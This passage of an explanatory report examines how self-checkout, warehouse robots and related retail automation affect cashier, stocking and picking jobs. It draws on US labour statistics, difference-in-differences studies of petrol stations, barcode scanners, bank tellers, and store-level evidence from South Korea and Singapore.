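# Self-checkout, warehouse robots and retail automation: the measured effect on cashier, stocking and picking jobs

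## Which jobs are at stake, and what does automating them mean?

Retail automation is the use of machines and software to do work that shop and warehouse employees have done by hand, such as scanning goods, taking payment, changing prices, carrying stock and collecting orders. Some of it only changes who does the work. At a self-checkout, customers scan and pay for their goods themselves, unpaid, usually while one employee watches several machines. Economists call this customer-employee substitution. An early example came in 1916, when Piggly Wiggly, a grocer in Memphis, Tennessee, let shoppers walk the aisles and fill their own baskets, which clerks behind a counter had previously done for them. Paid staff now do some of that work again when they fill online grocery orders.

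The work at stake is checkout, shelf stocking and order picking (collecting the items in a customer's order from shelves in a warehouse or shop). US statisticians count cashiers as one occupation, "stockers and order fillers" as another, and people who pack by hand as a third. Together the three had about 6.5 million jobs in 2025, or roughly one US job in 25.

### Jobs, pay and employers

Cashiers are the largest group. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Cashiers*, they held 3,106,300 US jobs in 2025 at a median wage of $15.81 an hour, compared with $24.51 for all occupations. Food and beverage retailers employed 30 percent of cashiers, petrol stations 19 percent, general merchandise retailers such as Walmart and Target 16 percent, restaurants and other food services 11 percent, and building-material and garden shops 5 percent. So about half of all cashiers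 work in the kinds of shop that have bought most of the self-checkout machines. Findings from supermarkets may not apply to cashiers at petrol stations or in canteens.

Stockers and order fillers held 2,804,300 jobs, with median pay of $37,330 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hand Laborers and Material Movers*. Most work in shops. The bureau's *Stockers and Order Fillers* lists 2,872,680 jobs in May 2023, including 889,180 in general merchandise retailing, 631,160 in food and beverage shops and 451,860 in warehousing and storage. Warehouses thus had about 16 percent of the jobs and paid an average of $21.13 an hour, compared with $16.43 in food and beverage shops.

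Hand packers and packagers are a smaller group, with 555,500 jobs and median pay of $36,280. Some box goods for shipment, while others bag groceries at checkout. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that shops may need fewer baggers as self-checkout, order pickup and delivery spread.

These annual figures assume a year of 2,080 paid hours, which most cashiers do not work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, based on its monthly survey of households, puts the number of cashiers at 2,490,000 in 2025. Only 1,005,000 worked full time (35 or more hours a week), according to FRED's *Employed full time* series for cashiers, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes from the same survey. About 60 percent therefore worked part time, though this share is approximate because the full-time series leaves out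 the self-employed. A cashier who works 25 hours a week at the median wage earns about $20,600 a year, well under the official $32,880. Part-time work is also common among hand laborers and material movers, the wider group that includes stockers, order fillers and hand packers, but most of that group work full time, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Work schedules also varied for 88.9 percent of cashiers in 2025, according to the *Cashiers* sheet from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of job requirements. A manager who needs fewer hours at the tills can usually shorten next week's shifts without dismissing anyone.

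### Which duties can somebody else do?

According to official job descriptions, cashiers do much more than scan items. They also process returns, answer questions, check the age of people buying alcohol or tobacco, and sometimes fetch orders for pickup or mop the floor. O*NET OnLine, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, also lists resolving complaints and making sure that checkout stations have enough cash and staff. Its *Job Duties Custom List* for cashiers includes stocking shelves, putting returned goods back and marking prices, which all overlap with a stocker's job.

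The table lists these duties beside the equipment that shops and warehouses already use. The official descriptions do not cover this equipment, so the right-hand column is a judgement.

| Occupation | Duty | Who or what else can do it today |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | Scan purchases | The customer, at a self-checkout or with a phone |
| | Take payment, give change and receipts | The customer and a machine; some machines take cards only |
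| | Bag purchases | The customer |
| | Sign customers up for reward programmes | The customer, in an app |
| | Count the money in the till | A cash-handling machine, for most of it |
| | Check a customer's age | In most shops, nobody: an employee approves the sale |
| | Handle returns, questions and complaints | Machines, in simple cases only |
| | Oversee self-checkouts | Cameras and software help; an employee still steps in |
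| | Stock shelves, fetch pickup orders, clean | Robots can clean floors; employees do nearly all the rest |
| Stockers | Receive and unpack goods | Conveyors and unloading machines, in some warehouses |
| | Fill shelves, set up displays | Almost nobody: employees do this by hand |
| | Mark prices | Electronic shelf labels |
| | Record stock, look for damage | Scanners, cameras and shelf-scanning robots, in part |
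| Order fillers | Retrieve the items of an order | Machines for the carrying, robot arms for some of the grasping |
| | Prepare orders for shipping | Packing machines, in part |
| Hand packers | Pack and label goods for shipment | Boxing and labelling machines, for many standard products |
| | Bag groceries | The customer |

The number of tasks that a machine or customer can take over is a poor guide to the hours at stake. On a busy shift, scanning and payment can take up nearly all of a cashier's time, while an age check takes seconds. A cashier on a quiet shift in a small shop may spend most of it stocking shelves and cleaning.

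### The technologies

Self-checkout, the most widespread of the shop technologies, has customers scan their goods and pay without the employee who does this at a staffed checkout. With scan-and-go, customers scan each item as they shop, using their own phone or a store handset, and pay in an app or at a terminal near the exit. In cashierless stores, customers don't scan anything. Cameras and shelf sensors track what each customer picks up, and software charges the customer's account afterwards. Amazon's Just Walk Out is the best-known system. Electronic shelf labels are small digital price displays that a central computer can update. They replace paper tags, which employees have to print and swap by hand.

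The equivalent split in warehouses is between carrying goods and grasping them. A goods-to-person system brings shelves or bins to a worker who stands still, which removes most of the walking from order picking. Picking arms are robot arms that use cameras and a suction cup or gripper to lift single items out of a bin. Many of these systems operate in fulfilment centres, the warehouses that store goods and pick, pack and ship online orders.

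### Tasks, jobs and hours

A task is one activity within a job, such as scanning, taking cash or checking a customer's age. A job is a position that one person holds, and it nearly always includes several tasks. Labour hours are paid hours of work. Automation affects tasks first, and the employer's response determines whether it also reduces hours and whether fewer hours mean fewer jobs.

Suppose a shop has 20 cashiers who each work 25 hours a week, 500 hours in all. After the owner installs self-checkouts, the shop needs only 400 cashier hours. The owner could let four cashiers go, wait for four to leave and not replace them, cut all 20 to 20 hours each, or keep everyone at 25 hours and move the spare 100 hours to stocking and online orders. Cashier work falls by 100 hours in every case. But a count of jobs would show a loss of four in the first two cases and no change in the others, even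 though every cashier in the third loses a fifth of their pay.

Displacement is the fall in demand for workers when a machine or a customer takes over one of their tasks. In the example, it is 100 hours a week in every version, even the one in which nobody loses pay, because there the lost hours were made up with other work in the shop.

Automation can also create work that offsets the jobs it displaces. If a machine makes a service much cheaper, prices may fall, customers may buy more, and the firm may need more people for its remaining tasks. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call a technology "so-so" when it replaces workers but raises productivity too little for this to happen much. Suppose a staffed checkout costs a shop 50 cents a basket and a self-checkout, including its machine, attendant and extra theft, costs 48. The shop has a reason to switch, but a two-cent saving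 will not noticeably lower prices or bring in more shoppers, so little new work appears to replace what the cashiers lost. If self-checkout cost 10 cents a basket, the outcome could be quite different. Real costs per basket vary with wages, theft and how busy the shop is, so it takes measurements to tell whether self-checkout is a so-so technology, and knowing that customers do the scanning is not enough.

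### Measuring the effect of a machine

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in places that adopted a technology with the change in places that did not. Comparing a shop before and after it installs self-checkouts is not enough, because other things, such as wages, online shopping and competition, change at the same time. Comparing shops that have the machines with shops that do not is not enough either, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

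In a hypothetical example, one group of shops installs self-checkouts in 2022 and a similar group does not. The table gives average cashier hours per shop per week.

| | 2021 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops that installed self-checkouts | 500 | 430 | −70 |
| Shops that did not | 480 | 450 | −30 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −40 |

Weekly hours fell by 70 in the shops with self-checkout, from 500 to 430. They also fell by 30 in the shops without the machines, for reasons that had nothing to do with self-checkout. The method assumes that the first group would have lost the same 30 hours without the machines, falling to 470, so the estimated effect of self-checkout is a loss of 40 hours a week, or 8 percent of the original 500. The difference in starting hours, 500 against 480, doesn't affect the estimate because the method compares only the changes in each group.

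The imagined 470 assumes that, without the technology, both groups would have changed by the same amount, which researchers call parallel trends. This assumption may be wrong if the chain put machines into shops that were already losing customers. Those shops might have lost 50 hours anyway, and the true effect would be only 20. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in the several years before the installation. If they did, the assumption is more believable but not proven, because something else could have affected one group in the year the machines arrived. The comparison also goes wrong if the machines affect the shops without them, for example by drawing away their customers. Those shops would then need fewer cashiers too, and the estimate would be too small.

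### Why employment counts are hard to read

National figures don't allow such a neat comparison. Their worst problem for this subject is that they count stockers and order fillers together. The official definition covers people who move goods to "fill shelves, racks, tables, or customers' orders", so if supermarkets cut 50,000 stocking jobs and added 50,000 jobs picking online orders, the total would not change. The category also leaves out some picking. "Laborers and freight, stock, and material movers, hand", a separate occupation with 2,940,300 jobs, includes some workers who retrieve products from storage and take them to loading areas. A warehouse robot could replace work in both categories.

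Cashier jobs are hard to count because cashiers may also do other work. An employee who spends half of each shift filling shelves may still count as a cashier. If the shop then makes stocking the main part of the job, the statistics can record one fewer cashier and one more stocker, even though the same person still works there.

Headcounts can also miss a cut in hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, the main basis for the 3.1 million figure, counts full-time and part-time employees alike, according to the technical note in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). If the shop with 20 cashiers cut their hours from 25 to 20, the survey would still count 20 cashiers.

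The two surveys differ on the size of these occupations. The household survey has 2.5 million cashiers and 1.7 million stockers and order fillers, while the employer survey has 3.1 million and 2.8 million. The household figure for hand packers is slightly higher, at 582,000 against 555,500. The surveys differ partly because the household survey counts each person once, by main job, while employers report every position, so someone with two part-time jobs appears twice in the employer survey. Job titles probably matter too, since a worker who tells an interviewer "I work in sales at Walmart" may end up in a different category from the one the employer would choose. A comparison over time has to stay within one survey. Even within the household survey, 2025 is harder to compare with other years because the government shutdown prevented data collection for October, so the annual averages cover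 11 months.

The employer survey is slow to reflect changes in the mix of occupations. Its May 2025 estimates pool six rounds of responses, the oldest from November 2022. The bureau updates each establishment's total employment to the latest year, but it models the mix of occupations from all six rounds. Replacing cashiers with self-checkouts changes that mix, so a sharp shift in 2025 would appear only partly in the 2025 estimates and would continue to show up over the next two years or so. The same caution applies to the bureau's projections to 2035, which start from the 2025 counts and show fewer cashiers and more stockers and order fillers.

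## How can a machine take over a task without eliminating the job?

When a customer scans a basket at a self-checkout, the shop saves a cashier's time, but it also needs an employee near the machines to approve alcohol sales, clear errors and help people who get stuck. Checkout work shrinks only if the shop saves more paid time at the tills than it spends on watching the machines:

Net change in checkout hours = attendant hours added − staffed hours freed

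Attendant hours are the paid hours of employees who watch the self-checkouts. Staffed hours freed are the hours the shop no longer needs at its staffed checkouts.

### A worked example

A hypothetical supermarket opens for 100 hours a week and uses 700 staffed checkout hours, so on average seven tills are open. The owner installs self-checkouts, and half of all transactions move to them. Shoppers with full trolleys mostly stay with the cashiers, so the half that moves takes up only a quarter of the scanning time. That frees a quarter of the 700 hours, or 175.

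If one attendant watches the machines throughout opening hours, the shop adds 100 hours and saves 175, so checkout work falls by 75 hours, or 11 percent. If the shop needs two attendants, it adds 200 hours, and checkout work rises by 25 hours even though customers ring up half the baskets themselves.

The table changes the share of scanning time that moves to the machines and keeps everything else the same.

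| Share of scanning time that moves | Staffed hours freed | Net change with one attendant | Net change with two attendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 70 | +30 | +130 |
| 25 percent | 175 | −75 | +25 |
| 50 percent | 350 | −250 | −150 |
| 75 percent | 525 | −425 | −325 |

A retailer that reports only the share of transactions going through self-checkout tells readers little about its labour hours. If that share is half, labour could fall by 250 hours if baskets are the same size at both kinds of till and one attendant is enough, or rise by 25 hours if self-checkout baskets are small and the machines need two attendants.

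The formula also assumes that managers can turn saved scanning time into fewer staff hours. If scanning time falls by a quarter, a shop with twelve tills open on a Saturday afternoon can easily close three, but late on a Tuesday evening, when only one is open, it has to keep that one staffed. A convenience shop with a single cashier on each shift may save no hours, because somebody still has to be in the building.

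### From hours to jobs

If each cashier at the invented supermarket works 25 hours a week, the store has 28 cashiers, and a loss of 75 hours is equivalent to three jobs. As in the earlier example of 20 cashiers, whether three people stop working there depends on what the owner does with the hours.

Many shops want a certain number of staff on the floor for safety or to deter theft, and the law sets a minimum for some businesses. Michigan, for example, required petrol stations to have at least one attendant on duty whenever they were open. Once a shop is at its minimum, further self-service may save customers time, but it doesn't reduce staff.

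Stores can move cashiers' spare hours to other duties most easily if the cashiers already fill shelves in quiet periods, because the change requires no new contracts or training.

Shorter shifts are less visible from outside than dismissals. Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout* recounts interviews with retail workers across the United States by a team from New America, a think tank. One cashier in a shop with eight self-checkouts said the company used them to "cut our hours, cut our manpower". A manager said the machines had eliminated four jobs. Interviews like these can't separate the effect of the machines from everything else happening in the shop, but they show that workers experienced the change as smaller pay packets as well as dismissals.

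The easiest way for an employer to reduce staff is probably to leave vacancies unfilled. Suppose a third of the shop's 28 cashiers leave in a normal year. That is about nine people, so the shop can reach its new staffing level in about four months by not replacing three of them. This hurts the applicants who would have got those jobs, and layoff figures don't include them.

Higher sales could in principle restore the lost hours. With 525 staffed hours and 100 attendant hours, the supermarket would need about 14 percent more business at its staffed tills to get back to 700. The saving is too small to attract that many shoppers through lower prices. At the median cashier wage of $15.81, cutting 75 hours saves the shop about $1,190 a week. If it sells $700,000 of goods a week and passes on the whole saving, ignoring the cost of the machines, prices fall by less than 0.2 percent. Shorter queues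 might attract more shoppers, but many of them would come from a competitor, which would then need fewer cashier hours.

### The task-based theory

Acemoglu and Restrepo have built a general theory out of this kind of reasoning. They treat production as a set of tasks, each of which an employer can assign to workers or machines, and in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) they use this theory to explain why automation only sometimes reduces the demand for labour.

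Displacement lowers demand for workers, but two other effects raise it. The productivity effect is the extra demand that can follow when automation makes a service cheaper. The reinstatement effect, as Acemoglu and Restrepo call it, is the extra demand that comes from new tasks for workers.

An industry's wage bill equals its value added (sales minus the cost of the goods and services it buys in) multiplied by the share of value added paid to workers. Automation lowers that share, new tasks for workers raise it, and higher productivity raises value added. Suppose a shop has value added of $200,000 a week and pays 60 percent of it, $120,000, in wages. If automation cuts the share to 58 percent, value added has to grow by 3.4 percent, to about $206,900, to keep the wage bill at $120,000. If value added grows by only 1 percent, the wage bill falls to about $117,200.

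Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their framework to US industry data. They attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before their paper to machines taking over workers' tasks faster, especially in manufacturing, along with slower creation of new tasks for workers and slower productivity growth.

New jobs do not always involve new kinds of work, however. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes these as closer to "more work" than to new work because the skills were already common or easy to learn, which also kept the pay low. Its example of a task that almost anyone can master quickly is shelf stocking. By this reasoning, automating such a task does not destroy a scarce skill, as automating an electrician's work might. The worker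 loses hours but can take an equally low-paid job elsewhere, if there is one.

### Why they call self-checkout "so-so"

According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu and Restrepo's standard examples of so-so technologies are self-checkout and automated telephone customer service. In MIT News' *Study*, Acemoglu called self-checkout "a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device". The shop pays less in wages, but customers now spend their own time scanning.

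Retailers buy self-checkouts to save money, but this is weak evidence that the machines raise productivity, because retailers don't pay for the customer's time. The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future, which Brookings quotes, accepts that self-checkouts probably raise productivity "by some amount", but objects that they displace many workers for a modest gain.

Counting the customer's time along with the staff's makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cashier rings up a small basket in two minutes while the customer waits. The purchase takes four minutes of human time, two of them paid. At a self-checkout, the customer takes three minutes and uses half a minute of the attendant's time, for a total of three and a half. Paid time falls by 75 percent and total time by about 12 percent. Total time falls because the customer, who had to be there anyway,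 now does the scanning. The saving is far smaller than the one in the shop's accounts, which include only paid time. If the customer needs four minutes instead of three, the total rises to four and a half, which is more than with a cashier. If self-checkout also spares the customer a five-minute queue, the gain is large.

So the "so-so" label depends on facts about queues and scanning speeds that can't be derived from the theory. The study behind the MIT News article doesn't provide them either. In it, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the change in wage inequality between groups of US workers from 1980 to about 2016, but they used data on machinery, software and robots in 49 industries, not on self-checkouts in particular. The quotation about self-checkout is an economist's well-informed judgement rather than a result of the study.

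### Petrol stations, 1977–1992

American petrol stations went through a similar change decades before supermarkets did, as customers began filling their own tanks instead of having an attendant do it. In 1972 about 8 percent of stations had some self-service pumps, and by 1992 about 80 percent did. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) measured how this affected the number of attendants.

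Basker and colleagues used gas stations' returns from the Census of Retail Trade for 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992. The returns give each station's number of employees, number of pumps, and gallons sold through full service and self-service. After removing incomplete returns, they had 152,700 observations of 109,300 stations, covering about a third of all US stations in each year. Stations in the sample had about 20 percent more employees than average.

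The census did not record how many employees were attendants, as opposed to mechanics, shop staff or managers, so Basker and colleagues had to infer it. They assumed that every fill-up needs a pump, a car and a fixed amount of an attendant's time, and that this time may differ between the two kinds of pump. A fill-up takes four minutes and 10.5 gallons, and an attendant works 34 hours a week, so one attendant who is constantly busy can serve 278,460 gallons a year. Dividing each station's gallons by that number gives its sales in units of attendant work. Basker and colleagues then estimated this equation:

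Employees = fixed staff + a × full-service units + b × self-service units

The ratio of b to a measures how much attendant labour a self-service gallon needs compared with a full-service one. The assumptions about minutes and gallons do not affect this ratio, because they scale both kinds of sale equally. Basker and colleagues also controlled for convenience stores, repair shops, ownership, state and year. They controlled for permanent differences between stations too, so their preferred estimate relies on changes within the same station over time. Many stations had rounded their gallon figures, which biases the estimates towards zero, so Basker and colleagues used the number of pumps of each kind to correct for the errors.

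In the preferred estimate, a self-service station needed about a quarter fewer attendants than a full-service station with the same sales, or three instead of four at 700,000 gallons a year. The estimated savings ranged from about 17 to 52 percent depending on the controls, so the evidence that self-service reduced the need for attendants is stronger than the evidence for a reduction of one quarter. The estimates also come from stations that chose to convert, which may have been changing in other ways that the controls don't capture.

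Three attendants remained because filling the tank was only part of the job. Somebody still had to watch the forecourt and take payment, since hardly any stations let customers pay at the pump in those years. Attendants had also checked oil, fixed tyres and handed out maps. Some of that work was disappearing anyway because newer cars needed fewer oil changes and had warning lights.

#### Why productivity figures overstate the gain

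Statisticians usually measure labour productivity as output per employee. At the station that sells 700,000 gallons, the four attendants average 175,000 gallons each. After the switch, the remaining three average about 233,000, a third more, although nobody fills tanks any faster. Customers now do the fourth attendant's work, but they aren't counted as employees.

Basker and colleagues estimated the size of this error by reducing self-service gallons by 23 percent, which treats customers' work as if attendants had done it. They compared the usual productivity measure with the adjusted one at stations that had no convenience store or repair shop and were outside the places that had banned self-service. The usual measure was 7.5 percent higher in 1977 and 20 percent higher in 1992. They took the difference, 12.5 percent, as the overstatement of productivity.

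Part of the gain was real, because self-service removes the paid time an attendant spends waiting for the next car. Self-checkout likewise removes the time a cashier spends waiting at a quiet till. In return for filling their own tanks, customers paid about 7 percent less than for full service in 1982. Basker and colleagues tried to use this discount to check their estimate, but the numbers did not match. Converting a typical pump saved about $1,680 a year in wages but gave up $5,740 to $10,740 in full-service charges. They attribute the gap to full-service stations charging far more than the service cost to drivers who disliked filling up themselves and would not go elsewhere.

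#### Attendants and total employment

Employment at places selling petrol rose over the same period, from 721,300 in 1977 to 817,263 in 1992, while the number of such places fell from 151,661 to 128,339. Basker and colleagues attribute part of the rise in employment to self-service, because as stations changed their pumps they also grew larger, closed repair shops, opened convenience stores and stayed open longer.

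The growth in employment doesn't show that self-service created jobs. In the paper's table, employment at businesses that the census classed as petrol stations was almost flat, at 672,673 in 1977 and 675,080 in 1992. Nearly all of the growth came from businesses classed as convenience stores selling petrol, where employment rose from 48,627 to 142,183. Some of those jobs may have moved from ordinary grocers, and some of the convenience stores would have opened even without self-service. The figures do show that employment in the trade can stay stable when the number of attendants per pump falls sharply.

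The work itself changed. Between 1979 and 1992, the share of workers in the industry who described themselves as attendants fell from about 46 percent to 27 percent. In New Jersey and Oregon, which banned self-service, it rose from 43 to 60 percent, though the sample there was small.

#### When the cashier goes too

Dutch companies went further and removed all staff from some stations, where customers pay at the pump by card. *The Impact of Process Innovation on Prices* (Soetevent and Bružikas, 2017) is a useful test of the productivity effect because it studies how this changed prices. It uses daily fuel-card records for 2,973 stations away from motorways between October 2005 and April 2011, when the unstaffed share of Dutch stations roughly doubled, to about a quarter. It compares stations that converted with similar stations that did not, using difference-in-differences.

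Prices at the converted stations fell by 1.0 to 2.1 percent in the week of conversion and stayed down. Soetevent and Bružikas found no significant fall at neighbouring stations. Customers therefore received some of the saving, but a discount of one or two percent is unlikely to make people drive much more, and an unstaffed station would not hire anyone if they did. Any jobs the discount created would be in other businesses, where drivers spent the money they saved. The study did not measure employment.

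### Barcode scanners

Barcode scanners took over the task of keying in prices, but they left cashiers in place and made them faster. They are mostly what Acemoglu and colleagues call a labour-augmenting technology, which helps workers do tasks they already do. Supermarkets began installing scanners in the early 1970s, but only 10 percent of US food stores had them by 1984.

*Raising the Barcode Scanner* (Basker, 2012) matched store-level data from the 1972, 1977 and 1982 Census of Retail Trade to records of which stores had installed scanners. Scanners raised a store's labour productivity by about 4.5 percent on average in the first few years, a small gain compared with the cost of installing them. The gain was larger in stores that sold more packaged goods, which fits the idea that scanners become more useful as more manufacturers print barcodes.

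A gain of 4.5 percent means that a store with 1,000 labour hours a week could serve the same customers with about 957. Some of the saved hours could come from work at the shelves, because a shop with scanners at the till no longer has to put a price sticker on every item.

Basker (2015), in *Change at the Checkout*, used city-level price data to estimate that scanners also cut grocery prices by at least 1.4 percent in their first decade. Early adopters contributed more than their share to the drop, as did stores in states with fewer restrictions on related changes in how shops operated. The drop is large for a technology in so few stores, which makes scanners more likely than self-checkout to have had a strong effect on productivity.

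Even so, hours probably did not recover fully. For a 1.4 percent price cut to raise sales volume by 4.5 percent, each one percent off the price would have to bring in more than three percent extra sales. A single supermarket might manage that by taking customers from its rivals, but supermarkets as a whole could not, because people don't eat much more when food is slightly cheaper. More likely, shoppers spent the savings on other goods, and jobs shifted to the businesses supplying them. Both of Basker's estimates cover the early years of a technology that later became universal, so neither shows how many cashiers it eventually replaced.

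### Bank tellers and cash machines

Economists often cite bank tellers when they argue that automation need not eliminate an occupation. Cash machines (ATMs) took over one of a teller's main tasks, handing out money, and when they became widespread in the 1980s many people expected tellers to disappear. Schickling (2026), chief economist of the investment company Vanguard, writes that the number of tellers per branch fell, but that cheaper branches softened the loss of jobs. Basker and colleagues, who compare banks with petrol stations, write that banks responded by opening more branches and that the remaining tellers did more to build relationships with customers.

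If each branch needs a quarter fewer tellers, a bank has to open a third more branches to employ as many as before. Banks could do this because staff were a large part of the cost of a branch and because banks competed for customers by being nearby. A supermarket that saves on cashiers has much less reason to open another store, since most of its costs are for goods.

The recovery did not last, and teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2010, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. Job advertisements have fallen by almost two thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* reports 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects 294,500 in 2035, a fall of 13 percent. The bureau attributes earlier growth in teller jobs to branch openings and the current decline largely to branch closures, as customers bank online and deposit cheques by phone. It also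 expects fewer tellers in each branch, because newer cash machines can issue cards and a teller on a video link can serve customers at several sites.

Cash machines alone did not eliminate the teller's job, because customers still needed a branch for everything else. Online banking removed much of that need and the reason to open more branches. Teller employment figures from the years when branches were spreading were accurate, but they would have made the job's long-run prospects look better than they were. A self-checkout study that follows shops for a year or two can miss later job losses in the same way.

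Even with the decline, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 26,800 openings for tellers a year, all to replace people who change occupation or leave the labour force. The projected loss is about 4,500 jobs a year. Banks could make a cut of that size without dismissing anyone by leaving some vacancies unfilled, although tellers may still lose their jobs when a branch closes.

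## How much cashier work did self-checkout replace in the stores studied?

Very few researchers have counted cashiers in the same shops before and after self-checkouts arrived. The most direct count comes from an office-supplies chain in South Korea, where only three shops had installed the machines. The number of cashiers working on a given day fell by about 4 percent, while the number of customers at the staffed tills fell by much more. Other researchers have timed cashiers in Singapore, interviewed supermarket managers in the United States and surveyed Korean restaurants that use ordering kiosks.

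### An office-supplies chain in South Korea

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *From Human Cashiers to Machine*, obtained daily records from a chain with more than 30 shops. They excluded logistics centres, outlets inside supermarkets and shops that closed, which left 20. Three of the 20 installed self-checkouts, in January 2022, October 2022 and February 2023. The records run from January 2021 to May 2023 and contain about 13,000 store-days (one shop on one day). They compared changes at these three shops with changes at the other 17 (difference-in-differences).

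After the self-checkout machines arrived, transactions at the staffed tills fell by 15.9 percent relative to the other shops. The number of cashiers fell by 4.1 percent, and each cashier handled 9.9 percent fewer transactions.

The average shop had 2.62 cashiers a day, so a 4.1 percent fall is only 0.11 of a cashier, or one fewer person at the tills on about one day in nine. If the shops had cut cashiers in proportion to transactions, the fall would have been 0.42 of a cashier, or one fewer person on about two days in five.

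Part of the gap arises because customers who left the staffed tills bought less than average. The average purchase at those tills rose by 7.4 percent, so sales there fell by only about 8 percent. Business customers, who tend to buy more at a time, used the staffed tills as often as before, while individual customers' transactions there fell by 16.6 percent. Another reason for the gap is that a staff of two or three is hard to reduce.

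The three headline figures are not quite consistent. If transactions fell by 15.9 percent and transactions per cashier by 9.9 percent, the number of cashiers must have fallen by about 6 percent, not 4.1. One explanation is that Kim and colleagues added one to each count before taking logarithms, a common way of handling zeros that shrinks percentage changes in small numbers. This would also reconcile the figures in their other comparisons. The real fall may therefore be closer to one fewer cashier on one day in six. That is still small, and similar to the labour saving that Basker estimated for early barcode scanners.

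#### What the count leaves out

Kim and colleagues counted the people who rang up sales on a given day, not the hours they worked, so their count misses shorter shifts and can understate the loss of labour hours. It can also overstate the loss, because it leaves out employees who spend the whole day helping customers at the machines and never open a till. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

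Oddly, the number of cashiers also fell more at the times of day when transactions at the staffed tills fell less. Transactions at these tills fell by 16 percent at peak times and 8.4 percent at other times, while the number of cashiers fell by only 2.9 percent at peak times and 5.7 percent at other times. Managers may have kept tills open at busy times to shorten queues and used fewer cashiers when the shop was quiet, or the difference could be due to chance.

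#### Three shops are very few

The estimate rests on only three shops that installed self-checkout, although the data cover thirteen thousand store-days. The first adopter accounts for nearly 60 percent of the days after installation, and the last had its machines for less than four months. If one cashier at the first shop quit for unrelated reasons and the manager never filled the job, that alone could lower the adopters' average by more than half a cashier a day, about five times the measured effect.

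Kim and colleagues checked their result by matching, or comparing each adopter only with the shops most similar to it before it installed the machines. The table shows the estimated change in the number of cashiers as the comparison group shrinks.

| Comparison group | Change in cashiers (percent) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 shops without machines | −4.1 | 1.0 |
| Four matched shops per adopter | −3.4 | 1.0 |
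| Three per adopter | −3.2 | 1.0 |
| Two per adopter | −2.8 | 1.1 |
| One per adopter | +0.7 | 1.2 |

The fall in staffing disappears when each adopter is matched with only one shop. That comparison uses the most similar shops, but only about six in total, so it is the most easily distorted by an unusual event at a single shop. The fall in transactions at the staffed tills stays between 14.8 and 16.1 percent in every version, so the evidence that customers moved away from those tills is much stronger than the evidence that staffing fell.

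The paper's account of staffing is inconsistent. In the abstract, Kim and colleagues report fewer cashiers after adoption, but in the introduction and conclusion they describe staffing as stable and argue that the machines support employees instead of replacing them. Their main estimate shows a fall in staffing while their closest match shows none, so citing only one of these numbers would be incomplete.

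### Why the share of transactions overstates the work that moved

Retailers and journalists usually describe the spread of self-checkout by its share of transactions. Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Self-checkout a Failed Experiment* cites an estimate that self-checkout handled 55 percent of US grocery transactions in 2022. Customers now do a smaller share of cashiers' work than that, because shoppers with full trolleys mostly use staffed tills.

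The best figure for the share of items bought at self-checkout is 19 percent, reported in University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Consumers prefer self-checkout when buying stigmatized products, study shows* (2025). It comes from a study by agricultural economist Rebecca Taylor and her colleagues, who analysed every afternoon transaction over three years at 51 shops of a large grocery chain in Washington, D.C., Maryland and Virginia. The data are from 2008 to 2011, when the chain was first installing the machines.

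The 19 percent and the 55 percent are not comparable, because they cover different shops more than ten years apart, and self-checkout spread a good deal in between. The table illustrates how far apart the two kinds of share can be in a single shop. It uses times from *Automation Enables Specialization* (Gong and Png, 2023), which found that supermarket cashiers in Singapore needed about 32 seconds to scan an average basket of 4.6 items, or roughly 7 seconds an item, and about 8 seconds to take payment. The table applies those times to a hypothetical shop where 55 percent of transactions go through self-checkout and the average basket there has five items.

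| Average basket at staffed tills | Share of items at self-checkout | Share of cashier time that moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 items | 55 percent | 55 percent |
| 10 items | 38 percent | 40 percent |
| 15 items | 29 percent | 32 percent |
| 20 items | 23 percent | 26 percent |

If shoppers at staffed tills buy three times as many items as those at self-checkout, a shop that reports 55 percent of its transactions at self-checkout has moved a little under a third of its scanning and payment work to customers. That share is slightly higher than self-checkout's share of items because payment takes about as long for a small basket as for a large one.

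Even this probably overstates how much work shifted to self-checkout, because customers tend to leave awkward items to cashiers. Taylor and her colleagues found that shoppers preferred a cashier for fresh produce, flowers and bulky bags of dog food. Fruit and vegetables often need weighing and a code, so they take longer to ring up than a tin of soup. Some shoppers chose self-checkout for privacy, and about 42 percent of condom sales and 43 percent of pregnancy-test sales went through it, but such items are a very small part of a cashier's work.

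In the same data, self-checkout transactions took on average 100 seconds longer than those with a cashier, which is a rough measure of the extra time for customers. In the earlier invented example, a small purchase took four minutes of human time with a cashier, two each for the cashier and the customer. If the customer takes 100 seconds longer at a machine and uses half a minute of an attendant's time, the total is four minutes and ten seconds. On those figures, self-checkout saves the shop money but no time overall, unless it also shortens the queue. The machines were early models, and newer ones may be quicker.

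### Payment machines in Singapore supermarkets

Gong and Png timed the cashiers in a field experiment, which gives the cleanest measure of how much till time a machine can save. The format they studied is a smaller change than self-checkout, because a cashier still scans and packs the goods and the customer then pays at a kiosk that takes cash and cards.

Four shops of a supermarket group temporarily had both ordinary tills and tills with payment kiosks. Over 38 days in December 2017 and May 2018, store managers moved cashiers between the two from day to day, so Gong and Png could compare each cashier's work at both. Across 152,246 transactions, the 38 cashiers served about 21 percent more customers per hour at the tills with payment kiosks.

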